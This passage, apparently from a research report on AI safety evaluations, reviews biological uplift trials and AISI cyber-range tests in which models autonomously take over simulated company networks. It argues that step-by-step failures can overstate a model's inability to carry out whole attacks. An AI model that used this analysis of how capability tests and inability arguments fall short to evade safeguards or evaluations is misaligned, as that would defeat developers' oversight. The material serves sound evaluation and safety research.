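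The trial counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. No measure met this standard in biology, though experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases. The team found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the test before wider release.

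It is hard to say why the two developers' results differ, because they tested different models, gave people different amounts of time and used different marking schemes. Gupta and colleagues' trial also has a strict rule, under which a model that helps people write new plans but not improve old ones does not count as giving material uplift.

Both trials measured only planning, which matters more for tacit knowledge. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to judge each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded. This makes the scores easier to compare, but they don't account for plans that would fail early because someone lacks the manual skill to carry out a step. They acknowledge that the experts' estimates of success are projections, since no study could let people carry out such plans.

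### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Researchers can, however, ask beginners to do harmless work that needs similar skills. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with eight people and basic laboratory protocols. The participants with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took the strong results as a sign that tacit knowledge might matter less than many people had suggested. It also acknowledged that a trial of eight people doing fairly basic tasks could not settle much, and it co-sponsored a larger study.

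Hong and colleagues ran that larger trial between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, four fifths of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Seventy-six had internet access with AI tools blocked, and 77 had internet access plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

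The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them objectives but no protocols, and no training beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people did so with the models and five without them. The researchers and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had expected far higher rates in both groups.

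| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by the panel | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If a model could talk beginners through the work, the trial should have found a large gap in success rates, and it did not. But with so few successes, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

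After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with no benefit, but it makes a fivefold or tenfold benefit very unlikely for the models of that time.

Other measures also tended to favor the group with models. In growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more people with models than without got at least that far. The models helped much less with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong answers.

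Two findings favour Ouagrham-Gormley's view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. The group with models rated them less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

The internet group's results are evidence against a bottleneck. Growing cells is supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of these beginners managed it with no mentor and no AI, and five completed all three central tasks. This suggests that the work in the trial doesn't strictly require a teacher, although most people would fail without one.

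If a developer used the trial to estimate P(c) for laboratory skill in an inability argument, the estimate would be about 0.05, rather than zero, for a beginner with a mid-2025 model. Because the group was small, anything from about 0.02 to 0.13 would fit the data. Even 0.02 is far too high for a lack of laboratory skill to rule out a catastrophe by itself, so the developer would have to show that other obstacles remain.

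Real attackers would face considerable obstacles that the study removed. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, divided the work into tasks and simplified some of them, so nobody had to complete a whole project alone. Ouagrham-Gormley would add that making an agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and that each later stage needs different skills and could fail. But attackers could take longer than eight weeks, and models have improved since the study. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

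### How Anthropic's claims moved

Anthropic's claims about its models changed faster than the laboratory evidence did. In February 2025, it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary protections because it considered the model far enough below its threshold for helping beginners. Three months later, it could no longer make that claim about Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. It also describes making such weapons as "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure", with one or more bottleneck steps in many cases. Anthropic did not use these bottlenecks to argue that the model could not uplift beginners. The company expected most of the danger to come from repeated help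 over a long period, which is also how somebody might gain practical skill.

No laboratory trial had shown that Claude could get a beginner past those steps, and Anthropic said it might return to lighter protections if further tests justified them. In February 2026, the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect, but this did not restore the old claim. The trial could easily have missed a doubling, so it is weak evidence that a model cannot help, particularly since newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

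By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the capability level for known weapons and claimed only that it had not reached the level for novel ones. Anthropic now says the model cannot replace scarce experts, but no longer says it cannot make up for a beginner's lack of practical skill.

That claim may become harder to maintain. A model that produces text would struggle to teach people to use their hands, but much of what an expert contributes is advice, which is text. If models keep improving at scientific judgement, they could close this gap without getting better at teaching laboratory work. Ouagrham-Gormley's research gives Anthropic some support. She argues that a programme depends on knowledge spread across a team, and a model that matched one expert would not supply that. No trial described here has tested this for novel weapons.

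### A trial that could settle the dispute

The trials so far have compared beginners who have a model with beginners who have only the internet. This shows what the model adds, but not whether a lack of tacit knowledge held the beginners back. A third group with an experienced teacher would test that, since both sides agree that people can pass on tacit knowledge by working together.

If all three groups did the same harmless work and about 7% of the internet group completed it, as in 2025, the other two groups' results would distinguish between the competing explanations.

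| With a teacher | With a model | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | Tacit knowledge is the obstacle, and models cannot supply it |
| 50% | 45% | Tacit knowledge is the obstacle, and models can supply most of it |
| 10% | 10% | Something else, such as time or persistence, holds beginners back |

The first row would be good evidence for the inability argument about beginners. The second would support Brent and McKelvey's main conclusion, but not their view that the work requires no tacit knowledge. The third would mean both sides had focused on the wrong obstacle.

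A trial's size and length matter as much as its design. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, a conventional calculation shows that a trial would need about 320 people per group, or about 950 across three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Running the trial for longer might be cheaper. If the extra time raised the internet group's success rate to 20%, about 80 people per group would be enough. A longer trial would also be closer than an eight-week one to the time somebody like Breivik would be willing to spend.

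The organisers should use current models, with whatever tools an attacker could add, and give participants more practice in using them. In the 2025 trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about something one cannot describe. A fourth group, made up of trained biologists from unrelated specialities, would show whether models help people who have general laboratory skill but lack experience of the particular work. The organisers would also have to say in advance which results would rule out uplift, or each side could claim that a middling result supported its view.

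Even this trial would cover only the laboratory stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that governments and companies keep key evidence about attackers and their technical bottlenecks confidential, and that the law often prohibits testing. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on the later stages of a real weapon, so claims about those stages would still depend on the history of programmes whose scientists did not have AI.

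## Whether failing single steps predicts failing a whole cyberattack

Many inability arguments assume that a model that fails a tested step will fail every attack that uses that step. Cyberattacks are a good place to check this assumption because testers can build a simulated company network, let a model attack it from beginning to end, and compare the result with the model's scores on single steps. Nobody can safely stage a whole biological attack to make the same check.

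If a model has a 1% chance of completing a step that every attack requires, its chance of completing any whole attack is at most 1%. This holds only if the 1% is the chance of achieving the step's purpose by any technique, with as many tries as the attacker can make. Tests usually measure only how often the model succeeds with one technique on a fixed budget.

Suppose every attack on some network has to get from an office computer to a server. Testers give the model a task that requires one particular technique for doing this, and it always fails. The result rules out attacks that use that technique, but the model may still be able to complete an attack if another technique also reaches the server.

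### The 32-step simulated attack

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with real software and weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network but no login details, and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second, succeeding in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The table also includes the older models' results, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compiled.

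| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (smaller budget) | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | About 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so a claim that a model cannot do something applies only to the version tested.

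The average number of steps completed is a poor guide to the danger. Mythos Preview completed 220 steps over ten attempts in April, an average of 22. Three complete attempts account for 96 of those steps, and the other seven averaged about 18. The model sometimes finished and sometimes stopped much earlier than the average, but a reader who saw only the average might conclude that it always stops about two thirds of the way through.

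Small changes in skill also have a large effect on the completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish only 3% of the time. Finishing 30% of the time would take a success rate of about 96% per step, and finishing 60% would take about 98%. Testers would need hundreds of attempts at single steps to tell 96% from 98%, yet the difference would double the number of successful attacks.

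Completing the range is limited evidence that a model could attack a well-defended network, because the range is an easy target. It has no defenders watching the network, it lacks some common protective software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. An easy target helps an inability argument, because failing on an unguarded network is better evidence of inability than failing on a guarded one.

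### Where the earlier models stopped

Some steps were harder than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a paper by Folkerts and colleagues, who designed the tests, as identifying two bottlenecks: moving between machines inside the network, and getting the data out. Both are necessary for this attack, so a model that could do neither would fail it.

It is harder to tell from a failed attack which capability the model lacked. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the stall alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to plan and keep going over a long task.

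The two explanations have different consequences for a safety claim. If GLM-5.2 lacked a skill, someone with that skill could do the one step and hand the rest back to the model. If it lost track of a long task, a person with little expertise might be able to help by keeping notes and dividing the work into short stretches. AISI ran the models alone, so its results cannot show how many of the stalls a person could have fixed.

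AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could complete it. Both got stuck on the ordinary office computing that came before the industrial part, so their failures gave almost no information about whether they could attack industrial equipment. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

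### A sevenfold gap

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) gives two estimates of the chance that a whole attack of this kind succeeds. One multiplies the probabilities of the steps, and the other comes directly from the newer Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones.

For the first estimate, the paper borrows values from the scenario of ransomware against small companies in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the only one of that study's scenarios for which human experts had estimated the effect of AI. It treats reconnaissance as certain to succeed and multiplies the other seven stages, each conditional on the earlier ones:

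$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.084$$

The second estimate is 0.60, about seven times as high. The paper describes both as estimates of the same quantity and calls the difference an "open modelling question". It uses 0.60 to calculate harm and keeps the product only as an illustration.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. The first factor, 0.60, is the chance of getting into the network, but the range gives the model access from the start. Without that factor, the product is about 0.14, and the gap shrinks from sevenfold to about fourfold. The borrowed values also describe ransomware, which locks files, while the range calls for a takeover of the network. In the paper, using other values for the two stages where models had struggled on the range only moved the product between about 0.05 and 0.12.

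Chance could explain a similar gap for an earlier model. The April result, three successes in ten attempts, is compatible with a true rate from about 0.07 to 0.65, which includes 0.084. But if the true rate were 0.084, six or more successes in ten attempts would happen only about one time in 20,000.

The step values also appear not to describe the range. The lowest is 0.50, and a chain cannot succeed more often than its least likely step. So if the true rate on the range is 0.60, at least one of the values must be too low for the range, however the steps are related. Because there were only ten attempts, the true rate could be 0.50 or a little less, but it would still be several times the product of the step values.

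### Why multiplying steps can give too low an answer

One likely cause is that attackers can try again. If an attack has *k* independent steps, each with a chance *p* of success per try, and the attacker gets *n* independent tries at each, the chance of completing the attack is

$$\left(1 - (1-p)^n\right)^k$$

If a model has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of an attack's ten steps and gets one try at each, it completes the attack with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. With two tries, the chance of failing a step falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so each step succeeds with probability 0.96 and the whole attack with probability 0.96^10, or about 0.66. A second try at each step therefore makes the same model about six times as likely to complete the attack.

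A model on a range can retry a step many times in one attempt, so the measured 0.60 already includes the benefit of retrying. An expert estimating the chance of completing one step may be picturing a single try. A larger budget has much the same effect as more tries. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Folkerts and colleagues found gains of up to 59% when they raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), with no sign of levelling off.

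Retrying helps less when failures have a lasting cause, such as the model not knowing a technique. If half of the 20% failure rate comes from lasting causes and half from bad luck, a second try raises the chance of completing each step only to about 0.89, and the chance of completing ten steps to 0.31.

Steps can also succeed or fail together. A model might average 80% on each step of a ten-step attack because it always completes each step on the half of networks that run familiar software, and completes each step only 60% of the time on the other half. It would then always complete the attack on the familiar networks and almost never on the others, for an overall success rate of about 50%. Multiplying the average scores would give 11%.

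| Ten steps, each with an average score of 0.8 | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| One try, steps independent | 0.11 |
| Two tries, half of all failures permanent | 0.31 |
| One try, steps succeed or fail with the type of network | 0.50 |
| Two independent tries at each step | 0.66 |

Conditional probabilities would account for the correlation between an attack's stages, but scores from separate tests are not conditional. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that its cyber model neglects this correlation.

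Alternative techniques are the most serious problem for a rule-out. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on each of nine steps and zero on the tenth. The product is zero, so a developer might report that the model cannot complete the attack. But if an untested technique would work half the time at the tenth step, the true chance of completing the attack is about 0.07. Retries and shared causes can also make a low estimate too low, but if the chance of success at a step is truly zero, they leave it at zero. An alternative technique can still make the step possible, because the zero score applies only to the technique that was tested.

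*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* allows for alternatives in its formula for getting into a network, where either of two methods is enough. Its section on biological risk makes the general point that a single small probability understates the chance of success when a stage has several interchangeable routes. Multiplying the stage probabilities then gives a lower bound on the overall chance of success, but an inability argument needs an upper bound.

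### A network with no planned route

The Last Ones contains weaknesses that its designers planted in a known order. AISI's hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the totals as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure fault cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run.

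The models found routes that the designers had not built into the network. No list of steps made in advance could have included all of those routes, so failure at the listed steps would not have ruled out success. AISI itself had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network's builders presumably understood its obstacles better than anyone else, but they overestimated how long those obstacles would stop the models.

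The models also skipped a step the designers had intended them to complete. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's setup let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. A safety argument based on the models' inability to break into those machines would have failed, even if they were unable to do it. AISI treats the mistake as a flaw in the test and plans to correct it, which is reasonable for measuring skill. But real companies also misconfigure their networks, so an analyst of real attacks cannot assume that such mistakes are absent.

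The result has considerable limits. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and its designers had disabled one Windows security feature for technical reasons. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most modern companies. The goal was to obtain a single administrator credential, so the test did not cover stealing data or staying hidden for months.

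In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

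A developer could reply that a security team would have stopped the model. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the defenders, like Jamieson O'Reilly's objection to the self-replication tests.

### Why passing every step is not enough either

Passing single steps does not show that an AI can complete a whole attack either. In a competition that the training company Hack The Box held in April 2025, AI teams did about as well as human teams on easy, one-step challenges, solving 19 of 20. But Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that humans far outperformed them on the final challenges, which took several steps.

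Later models show the same pattern at a much higher level. AISI's narrow tasks each test a specific skill, and six of them would take an expert at least eight hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six every time, even on a tight budget. GPT-5.5 was just as reliable on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the budget limit. Yet in the same report, Mythos Preview failed to complete the whole attack in The Last Ones in 4 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 failed in 7 of 10.

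Models that score equally on single tasks can also differ on a whole attack. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 narrow tasks, at every level of difficulty. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and GPT-5.3-Codex about 11. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which also averaged 11. AISI considers its ranges weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. Still, a developer who knew only the narrow scores would have had no reason to expect the models to differ on the range.

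An attack requires abilities that separate tasks do not. The model has to remember what it found hours ago, notice that an earlier conclusion was wrong, and decide when to give up on a line of attack. A tester who hands it one task at a time has already decided what it should work on next. These abilities belong in the capability graph as much as any technical skill. Showing that a model lacks them may not be enough for an inability argument, even though every long attack seems to need them, because a person can supply planning and a short attack needs much less of it.

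How well single tasks predict success on a whole attack also depends on the test. UC Today reports that Mythos Preview was broadly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on AISI's apprentice-level tasks, though neither of those two had finished the cyber range The Last Ones. The expert-level tasks did separate the models, and The Decoder gives success rates of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Harder tasks were therefore a better predictor than easy ones, but nobody could have worked out from a 16-point difference that Mythos Preview would finish the range and GPT-5.4 would not.

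How hard a task is for people is also an unreliable guide to whether a model will fail it. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on finding new flaws in real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The differences are small, but they don't support the premise that a model that fails the easiest routes will also fail the harder ones.

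### Which mistake is worse

A developer who infers too much from failed steps will declare a dangerous model safe. The opposite error, inferring too much from passed steps, restricts a model that could not have completed an attack and withholds skills that help defenders find and repair flaws. But a developer can lift restrictions after further tests, whereas an attack will already have done its damage by the time anyone learns that the inference was wrong.

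The developer has the burden of proof, so doubt about whether results on single steps predict results on a whole attack also weakens a claim of inability. Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps is a particularly bad basis for such a claim. The product is small for any long chain of steps, even if the model is capable, and most corrections based on the simulations would increase it.

Step tests remain useful for ruling out an attack when the model fails badly at something every version of the attack needs. GPT-4o averaged fewer than two of the 32 steps, so one lucky retry would not have let it finish. If a model completes half the steps, testers also need to run whole attacks and let the model choose its techniques.

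*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a rule of this kind, which would require a developer to add safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero. The rule fixes the budget at 100 million tokens and the number of attempts in advance. Under the statistical test the paper specifies, a single completion is enough to trigger the rule.

The number of attempts then matters a great deal. A model that finishes 5% of the time would fail all ten of ten attempts about 60% of the time, and so would usually escape the rule. The paper's table puts Opus 4.6 below 5% after ten failures, but ten failures alone are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. An attacker who ran the 5% model fifty times against unguarded networks would have a 92% chance of at least one success. AISI gives a price of about $85 for one such run with Opus 4.6, so fifty runs would cost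 about $4,250. A developer who made fifty attempts before release would pay the same amount and have the same 92% chance of seeing a success before an attacker did.
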